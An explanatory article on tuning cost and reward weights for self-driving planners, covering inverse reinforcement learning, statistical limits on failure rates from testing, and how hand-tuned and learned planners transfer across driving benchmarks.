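Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, faces the same problem. A designer who accepts a car's behaviour in a test, like a researcher who watches an expert driver, knows which option was best and wants to know which weights would make it best. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is usually large, a problem they call degeneracy.

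For a weighted sum, the set is again an intersection of inequalities. When behaviour lasts many steps, each difference vector is the expected feature totals after one action minus the expected totals after another. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses this description to choose demonstrations from which people can learn how a robot will behave.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward from the set by how clearly it separates the observed behaviour from worse behaviour. In the parked-car and pedestrian example, maximising the smaller of the two cost gaps gives a weight of about 18.6. With that weight, the car would wait 20 seconds behind the cyclist. If the road took 30 seconds to widen, the car would squeeze past, because waiting that long would require a weight above 23. This kind of rule is a sensible way to pick a starting point, but it adds no evidence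 about what the designer wants.

How much a test shows about the weights can depend on where the robot starts. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, with a goal in the top left corner. The best policy avoids the grey cell, even from the top right corner, where avoiding it requires a detour. A demonstration from another cell shows that grey is no better than white, but both could still have the same weight. A demonstration from the top right corner would show as much as the entire policy, because that is the only starting cell from which the robot takes a longer path to avoid grey.

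Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity in rewards inferred from behaviour from ambiguity that matters. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, is harmless because it doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment they consider. (Their tasks never end. If a task can end early, a constant reward per step affects whether finishing early is the best choice.) Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and observing behaviour in new environments can distinguish them.

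They illustrate the difference with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has value to it, or perhaps a square y on the way has some value too. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. This shows that y has value and limits how much less it can be worth than x.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a small number of them to determine the reward to any chosen precision, apart from scale and an added constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between staying in a third state and taking a gamble between the best and worst. Each answer halves the range of possible values for the third state. A single environment can contain such a choice for every state, so the number of environments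 grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

A designer can use the same idea to tune the weight in the cyclist example. To halve the range of 6 to 50, the designer needs a scenario where the lower-cost choice changes at a weight of 28, such as one that offers passing at once with P = 1 or waiting 28 seconds with P = 0. Deciding which choice is right is the hard part, since people may have no firm opinion on whether 28 seconds is too long to wait.

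Real experimenters can't build every environment, so Amin and Singh also tried 10-by-10 mazes where they could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was off by more than 5 on average for some square's value.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse what remains unknown about a reward even with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, a reward inferred from the full optimal policy in one environment is good enough to compute an optimal policy in that same environment.

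But watching an optimal agent reveals little about the rewards in places it never goes. The observer learns only that entering those places isn't worthwhile, so the rewards there could be almost anything. Rankings can also reveal too little. As in the crash-versus-parked check, the right order of outcomes doesn't determine how much risk of a crash is acceptable.

A change in how the world responds to actions can make the ambiguity matter again. Suppose that braking late on a dry road leads to a clean stop 90% of the time and a skid 10% of the time, while braking early always has a reward of −1 because of the lost time. Compare two possible rewards for braking late:

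| Reward for a clean stop / skid | Average on a dry road | Average on ice, with skids half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −9 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a dry road, both functions favour braking late, so no amount of data from that road can distinguish them. On ice, the first favours braking early while the second still favours braking late. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If the data determine only each action's average reward in the original environment, then wherever the environment's response to an action changes, the learned function can imply any average reward for that action. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and a hand-written sum of a few fixed features leaves less freedom.

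*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that more rewards fit the same behaviour if the observer does not know how heavily the agent discounts the future. It also describes earlier results for agents that usually, but not always, pick the better option. If two such agents share a reward but have different, known discount factors, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from their behaviour. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factors, however, may find no reward that fits, or exactly one that fits but is false.

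Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar gaps when all the data come from one environment, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce them. In the braking example, watching the driver on ice would help because the average there gives the skid five times as much weight as it does on a dry road. If the driver brakes early on ice and late on a dry road, the reward can't be zero for both outcomes.

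## How many tests are needed and what they guarantee

Difference vectors show whether the tests cover one particular new scenario, but nobody can list every scenario a car will meet. Without that list, statistics can still provide a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on how often the car will fail. The limit is easiest to work out when the tests and the scenarios in use come independently from the same distribution. A designer could approximate this by recording a year of ordinary driving and picking test scenarios from it at random.

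### The rule of three

Suppose the car fails in a fraction p of all scenarios. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a worse car has a smaller chance. So if a car passes all 300, either its failure rate is below about 1% or the designer has seen a result that had less than a 5% chance.

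For other values of n, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

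The 95% describes how reliable the method is. The chance that this car fails in under 1% of scenarios may differ, because it also depends on which failure rates were plausible before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such upper limits can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. For example, a designer who uses 1% to predict next year's failures will probably predict too many. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected failure rate after 300 passes and no failures is 1/302, or about 0.33%.

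The tests also have to be independent. If 300 clips come from ten drives, and the clips from each drive are nearly identical, the designer has closer to ten tests than 300. Ten passes with no failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%, with 95% confidence.

### The price of tuning on the tests

The rule of three assumes that the designer fixed the weights before seeing the tests. Suppose the designer tries 1,000 weight settings on the same 300 scenarios and keeps one that passes them all. A setting that fails in 2% of scenarios has a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 tests. But if all 1,000 settings were that bad, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass every test would be about 90%.

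The limit can account for this if the designer listed K settings in advance. A setting with a failure rate above ε passes n tests with probability less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such setting on the list passes is therefore less than K·e^(−εn). Making that equal to 0.05 gives

ε = ln(K/0.05)/n

| Settings on the list (K) | Limit after 300 passes | Passes needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
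| 1 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 530 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 1,682 |

The limit rises slowly with K because it depends on log K. It is also pessimistic, since similar weights tend to fail in the same scenarios.

The limit covers every setting on the list at once, so the designer can adjust the weights after each result as long as the final setting is on the list. In the conversational system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, six integers from 1 to 10 allow at most a million settings, so the last row would cover any tuning of those integers. Six weights stored as 32-bit numbers allow up to 2¹⁹² settings, which raises the limit to 45%. If the designer responds to a failure by inventing a new term, the limit can't be calculated this way because there is no list of settings to count.

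### Held-out scenarios

A designer can avoid this problem by keeping some scenarios out of tuning and using them only to test the final weights. Because those scenarios had no part in choosing the weights, it doesn't matter how many settings the designer tried. If the final weights pass 300 held-out scenarios without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1% again.

Holding scenarios out leaves fewer for tuning. With 600 scenarios, a designer could tune on half and test on the other half, which would give a limit of 1%. Tuning on all 600 would give a limit of 0.9% with 10 settings on the list and 1.7% with 1,000. The limits are equal at 20 settings, and holding out half gives a lower limit when the list is longer.

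If the weights fail a held-out scenario, the designers will want to fix the fault and test again on the same set, but the new weights then depend on what the designers learned from it. The limit rises with the amount each test reveals to them. Suppose they allow themselves three attempts, and a colleague tells them only whether all 300 scenarios passed. There are then three possible versions of the weights, one for each attempt, so K is 3 and the limit is 1.4%. If the colleague also names the first scenario that failed, the second version could be any of 300, one for each answer, and the third any of 90,000, one for each pair of answers. Including the first version, K is then 90,301 and the limit is 4.8%. If the designers watch every run, the number of possible versions is so large that the limit is practically useless.

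Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm called Thresholdout that rations this information. An analyst asks for an average, such as a pass rate. The algorithm computes it on both the tuning data and the held-out data, and proceeds as follows:

1. If the two averages are close, it returns the one from the tuning data, which reveals very little about the held-out data.
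2. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and takes one unit from a budget B.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single scenario can change the probability of an answer. With n held-out scenarios, a budget of B and noise of scale σ, the privacy parameter is 2B/(σn), and a smaller value means a tighter limit. For a budget of 10 and noise of 0.05, the parameter is 0.04 with 10,000 scenarios, so replacing one scenario changes the probability of any answer by at most about 4%. With 300 scenarios the parameter is 1.33, and the probability could almost quadruple. The method also suits rough pass rates better than rare failures, because noise of 0.05 hides the difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

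*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that Thresholdout is also limited in how many bad hypotheses it can handle, a number that grows only with the square of the held-out set's size. For a team that tunes a cost function every week, setting aside fresh scenarios for each release is simpler than using Thresholdout, if the team can collect enough of them.

### The scenario approach

For weights that can take any value, control theory offers a limit that depends on the number of weights and not on the number of settings. Calafiore and Campi developed the method, which they call the scenario approach. It applies when a designer has to choose d numbers, written x, that

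- minimise a convex function f(x), and
- satisfy a constraint g(x, δ) ≤ 0 for each of N randomly sampled scenarios δ, where g is convex in x.

Convexity matters here because it means that if two settings satisfy a constraint, every setting on the straight line between them does too.

The violation probability V is the chance that the solution breaks the constraint of a new scenario from the same distribution. Campi and Garatti's theorem, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) gives it, limits the chance that V exceeds a chosen ε:

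P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The theorem requires independent samples and a unique solution. It holds for any distribution of scenarios, including one the designer does not know. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) sketches the proof, whose main idea is that at most d of the scenarios determine the solution. Removing all the others would not change the solution, so they act somewhat like held-out tests.

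If d is 1, the sum has only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the theorem gives the rule of three. This applies to the earlier cost T + a·P if the designer always takes the smallest weight a that passes every test. After 300 random scenarios, the limit on the failure rate is 1%, even though a could have been any positive number.

A function with six weights has five ratios to set, so d = 5. With N = 300 scenarios, the sum equals 0.05 when ε is about 3.0%, so the designer can be 95% confident that the chosen weights fail in at most 3.0% of scenarios. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 913 scenarios. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a formula that is easier to calculate by hand, (2/N)·(ln(1/β) + d), where β is the accepted chance of error. It gives 5.3% for the same case. The exact sum can't be improved in general, because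 it holds with equality for problems where exactly d scenarios always determine the solution (*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, 2024).

Tuning can meet these conditions if the cost is a weighted sum and the designer knows the right option in each scenario. With one weight fixed, the tests then give inequalities that are linear, and therefore convex, in the other weights. The designer also needs a rule for picking a single setting, such as choosing the weights that satisfy the inequalities and are closest to the starting guess, because the theorem covers only the setting the rule picks.

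Hand tuning usually breaks at least one condition. Designers tend to stop at the first weights that work, and they add terms after seeing failures, which changes d. They also often accept more than one behaviour. Suppose a car at a junction can pull out at once (T = 0, P = 1), edge out slowly (T = 3, P = 0.5) or wait (T = 10, P = 0). The designer accepts pulling out or waiting but rejects edging out because it confuses other drivers. A weight of 5 makes the car pull out and a weight of 15 makes it wait, but a weight of 10, which lies between them, makes it edge out, so the problem isn't convex.

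Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, since small changes in the weights can produce very different agents after training. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) covers methods for nonconvex problems. In practice, testing on held-out scenarios is often easier, because the rule of three doesn't depend on how the designer found the weights. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the scenario theorem with separate validation tests.

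### How far a car must drive to show that it rarely kills

A failure rate of 1% per scenario would be far too high for fatal crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many test miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, treating each mile as one test. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a car would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death.

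NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the latest full-year rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which changes the required test distance to 272 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The required distance increases as human driving gets safer. At the 2021 rate of 1.38, it would have been 217 million miles.

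Those distances assume that nobody dies during testing. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed if deaths occur at a realistic rate. The table recalculates their figures for deaths using the 2025 rate and keeps their 2013 rates for injuries and crashes.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in testing | 272 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
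| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.7 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11.2 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, as the blog Driverless Future points out, because deaths in the same crash aren't independent. In the blog's figures there are about 92 fatal crashes for every 100 deaths, so counting crashes would raise the 272 million miles to only about 297 million.

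A designer who is still tuning has a bigger problem, because new weights can change how the car drives. Strictly, the count of test miles starts again after each change, unless the designer can show that the car would have driven the earlier miles the same way with the new weights.

Companies can collect that many miles after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. For the period to March 2026, it reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. That difference is large enough to measure well over this distance. The figures don't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate, because the company counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths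 over 270 million miles.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Martyn Thomas added the condition that the cars must drive these distances "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

### When use differs from the tests

All of these limits assume that tests and use have the same distribution. Suppose 5% of the scenarios in use are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and the other 95% match them. The car could fail in every new scenario, so the designer has to add up to five percentage points to each limit:

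| Tests | Limit if use matches the tests | Limit if 5% of use is new |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, weights fixed beforehand | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 passes, weights chosen from a list of 1,000 | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 300 sampled scenarios, five adjustable numbers | 3.0% | 7.9% |
| 30,000 passes, weights fixed beforehand | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Running a hundred times as many tests barely improves the last column. Held-out scenarios from the same recordings as the tuning scenarios do not help either, because both sets will lack the same things.

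The failure rate can also rise without any new scenarios, if existing ones become more common. Suppose one test scenario in 1,000 has ice on the road, and the car always fails on ice but nowhere else. Its failure rate over the tested distribution is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests. If it passes them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, which is correct for the tested distribution. But in a winter when one scenario in ten is icy, the car fails 10% of the time, ten times that limit.

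Random testing reveals the least about rare scenarios. A designer needs about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a scenario that occurs once in 10,000. Showing that the car fails in at most 1% of such cases requires 300 examples, which would take about 3 million random tests.

Road safety varies widely from place to place. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, although Rhode Island's figure is based on only 37 deaths. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, and adjusts for which parts of a city the cars drive in. But the cities in its data have no significant snow, and its human benchmarks leave out freeways. In July 2026, the company said it would soon begin driving without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, where snow is common. Its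 earlier record contains almost no direct evidence about driving in snow.

The car itself can also change the distribution. If pedestrians learn that a new car always yields, more of them may step out in front of it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* studies this kind of problem. Its version of the scenario theorem applies to one fixed decision and scenarios sampled from the conditions that decision produces, and it bounds the violations under those same conditions. If the designer releases different weights and people respond to them, the bound no longer applies directly.

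### Stress tests and deliberate searches for failure

Because random tests rarely include dangerous scenarios, designers also build difficult ones, such as a child running out from behind a bus. One failure proves that the cost function can fail in that scenario, provided the simulation is realistic. This is often the most useful test result, since it shows the designer what to fix. Designers can also compare two sets of weights fairly by testing both on the same difficult scenarios.

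Tests on scenarios designed to be difficult don't show how often the car will fail in use. Suppose a car fails 50 of 100 such scenarios. If these scenarios make up one in a hundred of those on real roads, they add 0.5 percentage points to the car's failure rate, but if they make up one in a million, they add only 0.00005. The testers need a separate estimate of how common the scenarios are, which is hardest to get for rare ones.

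Designers can get a limit that holds even when the mix of scenarios changes by sampling each kind separately. Suppose the car passes 300 random scenarios on ice and 300 on dry roads. Its failure rate is then below 1.23% on each surface, with 97.5% confidence for each. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the overall failure rate is below 1.23% whatever the mix of ice and dry roads. This takes twice as many tests as the original 300, and the limit still depends on the icy tests resembling the ice that the car will meet.

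A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. If it checked every point on a grid of speeds and distances, it proves that the car passes the tests at those points, but not between them or with a hazard that the grid leaves out. If a person or an algorithm picked scenarios that seemed likely to cause a failure, the rule of three doesn't apply because the scenarios are not a random sample. Testers can check the search by running it with weights they know are bad. In the earlier example, a weight of 10 makes the car squeeze past a cyclist. If the search misses this, it is poor evidence that better weights are safe.

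Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, scenario tests and accelerated testing in addition to road testing, but they doubt that even these can establish safety before release. They suggest pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A pilot with few cars limits the number of people at risk while the designers find out which scenarios their tests left out.

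## How tuned functions have performed in unfamiliar driving scenarios

Some researchers have tuned planners in one setting and then run them in another with the same weights. Look (2026) did this with sixteen planners that use textbook methods in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. Each planner combines one of four methods for finding a path with one of four methods for choosing how fast to drive along it and how far to deviate from it.

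*Look* set the cost weights and safety margins by random search on 120 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The tests were open loop, meaning the planner proposed a trajectory, software compared it with the human driver's, and the recording continued regardless. The search favoured weights that produced trajectories close to the human's and free of collisions.

### Weights copied to a new simulator

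*Look* then used the same settings in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, where the planner controls the car and each plan starts where the previous one left it. HUGSIM renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds cars that stand in the road, approach, cross or steer straight at the planner's car. Each of its 436 scenarios starts at 1 metre per second, and a collision ends the run. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by an average mark for safety and comfort.

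The baseline was UniAD, a neural network that detects objects in camera images, forecasts their movements and plans a trajectory. The textbook planners used UniAD's detections and forecasts, so only the planning differed. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and the table gives the scores of the other sixteen planners.

| Source of the path | Lattice | Optimisation | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
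| Reference line along the road | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* (search on a grid) | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* (search using turns a car can make) | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* (tree of random drivable paths) | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

The lattice method, used in the planner by Werling and colleagues, samples many candidate trajectories. Optimisation adjusts the steering and acceleration step by step to lower the cost. Speed search keeps the path fixed and sets only how far along it the car should be at each moment. The dynamic window method selects from the arcs that the car could start driving within half a second.

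Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's. The best scored 41.8, which was 9.7 points above UniAD's (standard error 1.4), while the average for all sixteen was 33.5. Picking the best planner after the test exaggerates its advantage a little. If all sixteen were equally good, the highest score would typically be two or three points above the average by chance, but it was 8.3 points above.

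On nuScenes, the lattice on the reference line came closest to the human drivers, with an average error of 0.735 metres against 0.947 for UniAD's planner. A designer who had only these results would have chosen it, but on HUGSIM it gained 2.8 points, which is within about two standard errors of zero. The planner that came first on HUGSIM had come sixth on nuScenes. It came tenth on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, for which Look tuned separate weights on 84 training scenarios.

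Speed search did worst on HUGSIM, averaging 29.4. With its tuned weights, it barely accelerated from the starting speed and completed little of the route. A likely cause is that the weights were tuned open-loop. In a recording, every new plan starts at the human driver's speed, so weights that make the car accelerate slowly are barely penalized. In a closed loop, each slow plan makes the next one start at a low speed. With weights tuned in closed-loop simulation, the same method scored between 75 and 84 on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, so it can drive reasonably well with other weights.

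### Which obstacles the copied weights could handle

The gain of the best textbook planner depended on what the other car was doing:

| Added car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
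| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the planner's car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner usually treats a standing car as an obstacle and finds a path around it. For a moving car, it compares the two cars' expected positions at each time step. Neither calculation requires the street to resemble one from the tuning set.

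The textbook planner also started more slowly, but caution alone does not explain its results. It gained an average of 4.0 points in scenarios where it was much slower than UniAD's planner over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where their speeds were nearly equal.

The planner with tuned weights outscored UniAD's planner by 11.9 points on HUGSIM scenes reconstructed from nuScenes, 12.7 on those from Waymo and 10.8 on those from PandaSet. The gain was only 6.5 points on KITTI-360, where both planners scored low. If the weights had mainly fitted peculiarities of nuScenes, the gain should have been clearly larger there. However, UniAD also learned from nuScenes, so its planner may have done best there too, which could hide such a difference.

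HUGSIM's score ignores driving direction, so planners lose no points for using the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which penalises this, planners that searched for their own path often lost points by cutting corners through the oncoming lane. Some of the winner's gain on HUGSIM may therefore come from driving that a better score would penalise. UniAD, published in 2023, is also no longer the strongest learned model to compare against, as the newer WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 scenarios.

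### Hard scenarios chosen with one planner's failures

Dauner and colleagues concluded that "rule-based planning generalizes" after the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, beat leading learned planners in closed-loop simulation. PDM-Closed, which builds on that formula, did even better, scoring 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenarios of 14 types. An early version of a hybrid planner that drives in the same way scored 93 in both kinds of traffic on the hidden test scenarios of the 2023 nuPlan competition. These results are good evidence that the approach works in new scenarios of the same 14 types, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not specifically test unseen towns or new types of scenario.

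On another set, Test14-hard, PDM-Closed scored about 65 with replayed traffic and 75 with reactive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the set's makers used PDM-Closed's results to choose the 20 hardest scenarios of each type, so this selection may explain part of the drop from 92.

This choice puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against other planners. Suppose planners A and B each fail 80 of 1,000 scenarios, with 20 failures in common. On a hard set built from A's 80 failures, A passes none and B passes 60, or 75%. A set built from B's failures would reverse the result, even though both planners pass 92% of the full thousand.

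Other planners' results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Look collected published scores for several planners on both sets and added the lattice planner, here following the route from nuPlan's map:

| Planner | Replayed traffic, ordinary / hard | Drop | Reactive traffic, ordinary / hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 / 65.1 | 27.7 | 92.1 / 75.2 | 16.9 |
| Lattice on the map route | 90.0 / 75.3 | 14.7 | 90.4 / 79.3 | 11.1 |
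| PLUTO (learned, with rules) | 92.9 / 80.1 | 12.8 | 89.7 / 76.9 | 12.8 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 / 76.0 | 13.9 | 82.8 / 69.2 | 13.6 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.3 / 78.9 | 15.4 | 92.9 / 82.0 | 10.9 |

The four planners other than PDM-Closed lost between 11 and 15 points on the hard set, so its scenarios are harder for all the planners. PDM-Closed lost about 14 points more than their average with replayed traffic and about 5 more with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed did fail in these scenarios, but the set contains more of its failures than a neutral selection would. The lattice planner's lead over PDM-Closed on this set is therefore weak evidence that the lattice planner handles difficult traffic better.

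### Scenarios that require negotiation

Distelzweig and colleagues also report results on interPlan, a benchmark that Hallgarten and colleagues published in 2024. It adds 80 hand-designed scenarios in eight categories to nuPlan, with conservative and assertive versions of the usual rule-based traffic. PDM-Closed's overall score fell by more than half:

| PDM-Closed's score for | Ordinary nuPlan scenarios | interPlan |
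|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.1 | 41.7 |
| Avoiding collisions | 97.9 | 91.3 |
| Progress along the route | 90.3 | 44.9 |
| Comfort | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 99.5 | 100 |

The hand-written planner still avoided most collisions and stayed on the road, but it covered much less of the route. Its score fell by 50 points, compared with 57 points (from 82.8 to 25.8) for Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers. With only 80 scenarios, a single scenario can change the average by more than a point.

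The same pattern appeared in Interactive1k, a set of 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings. Distelzweig and colleagues selected them with a formula based on features of the recorded traffic, such as crossing paths and near-collisions, rather than on one planner's failures. Against rule-based traffic, PDM-Closed scored 24.0 on this set and 63.7 on 1,000 scenarios drawn at random. On the interactive set, it reached its goal in 24.8% of scenarios, caused a collision in 1.7% and left the road in 0.7%. In nearly three quarters of the scenarios, it didn't reach its goal, cause a collision or leave the road.

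A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 46.7 on the interactive set. It reached the goal in 80.2% of scenarios but caused a collision in 4.0%, more than twice as often as PDM-Closed. The benchmark gives a drive zero if the car causes a crash or never reaches the goal, so the policy's higher score depends on treating those outcomes as equally bad. If each collision also subtracted the value of ten perfect drives, a penalty few people would consider too harsh, PDM-Closed would score slightly higher.

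### The same streets with different traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps nuPlan's scenarios but changes how the other vehicles behave. In the usual reactive traffic, cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they keep to the lane centre and respond mainly to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* uses a neural network trained on recorded traffic to produce more varied behaviour, such as yielding at junctions and cutting in. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car, while the rest replay their recorded movements.

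| Planner | Random scenarios, rule-based / learned traffic | Hard scenarios, rule-based / learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 / 90.6 | 75.2 / 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 / 88.5 | 68.8 / 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 / 85.0 | 60.3 / 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 / 66.3 | 52.4 / 51.1 |
| Replay of the human drive | 75.9 / 94.3 | 68.8 / 85.9 |

PDM-Closed's score barely changed on the random scenarios, and it remained ahead. It lost 8 points on the hard scenarios, where Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtook it. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simplified traffic and that learned planners improve when the traffic is more realistic. Most learned planners in their comparison improved, but RasterModel got slightly worse.

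The last row suggests another reason for the change. Replaying the original human drive scored 17 points higher on the hard scenarios with the new traffic, although the car's intended movements were the same. The new traffic is more compatible with the recorded human drive, so planners trained to imitate such drives may also benefit. The new traffic model is probably more realistic than the old one, but it does not help all planners equally.

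The new scores on the hard set are also close to those with replayed traffic, where PDM-Closed scored 65.1 and Diffusion Planner 76.0. Much of the reversal therefore appears even without vehicles that react like human drivers. It may come mainly from removing the rule-based traffic. The hard set still over-represents PDM-Closed's failures with both kinds of traffic.

In the new traffic, PDM-Closed avoided outright failure about as often as the learned planners. It scored above zero in 81% of hard scenarios, compared with 79% for PlanTF and 84% for Diffusion Planner. But it was more likely to do poorly on at least one main measure without failing altogether. It scored above half on every main measure in only 47% of the hard scenarios, compared with 67% for PlanTF and 65% for Diffusion Planner.

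### Simple and many-term rewards

Changing the traffic affected PDM-Closed's collision rate less than that of a policy Distelzweig and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. The policy learned by driving among copies of itself, with a reward that covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. On the interactive set, the policy caused collisions in 0.5% of scenarios with those copies, 4.0% with rule-based traffic and 21.2% with replayed traffic, which cannot react. PDM-Closed caused collisions in 0.9%, 1.7% and 3.1% of scenarios, respectively.

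The researchers also trained a policy with a many-term reward, which adds terms for comfort, lane alignment and other aspects of driving style. The gap between familiar and rule-based traffic was even wider with this reward. The extra terms may not be the cause, because the many-term reward also has larger penalties. By the published formulas, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 1.5 points under the simple reward and 4 under the many-term reward, while reaching the goal adds 1 point under both.

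The extra collisions happened because the policy had learned to avoid copies of itself, and that skill transferred poorly to other drivers. They don't show that either reward ranks outcomes wrongly, since a collision reduces both rewards in any traffic. Unlike a planner, which evaluates its cost function before every move, the policy stops calculating the reward once training ends and chooses actions from what it has learned.

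### Hand-designed and learned cost maps

*PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these complications by comparing hand-designed and learned costs inside one planner. The researchers added a cost map to WoTE, a learned planner that scores 256 candidate trajectories. The map marks places around the car to avoid or prefer, and a trajectory's score falls if it passes through high-cost places. In one version, the researchers designed the costs by hand. In another, a neural network produced a map with four layers, for moving obstacles, fixed obstacles, off-road areas and preferred lanes.

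The learned version still uses weights that the researchers set by hand, +1 for each of the three hazard layers and −1 for preferred lanes. Training therefore changes what the map shows, but not how the planner adds up the layers.

They tested both versions on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from nuPlan recordings, and grouped the scenes by WoTE's own score:

| Scenes | Number | WoTE alone | Hand-designed map | Learned map |
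|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (WoTE below 70) | 990 | 24.2 | 39.3 | 56.5 |
| Medium (70 to 90) | 2,961 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| Easy (90 or above) | 8,196 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |
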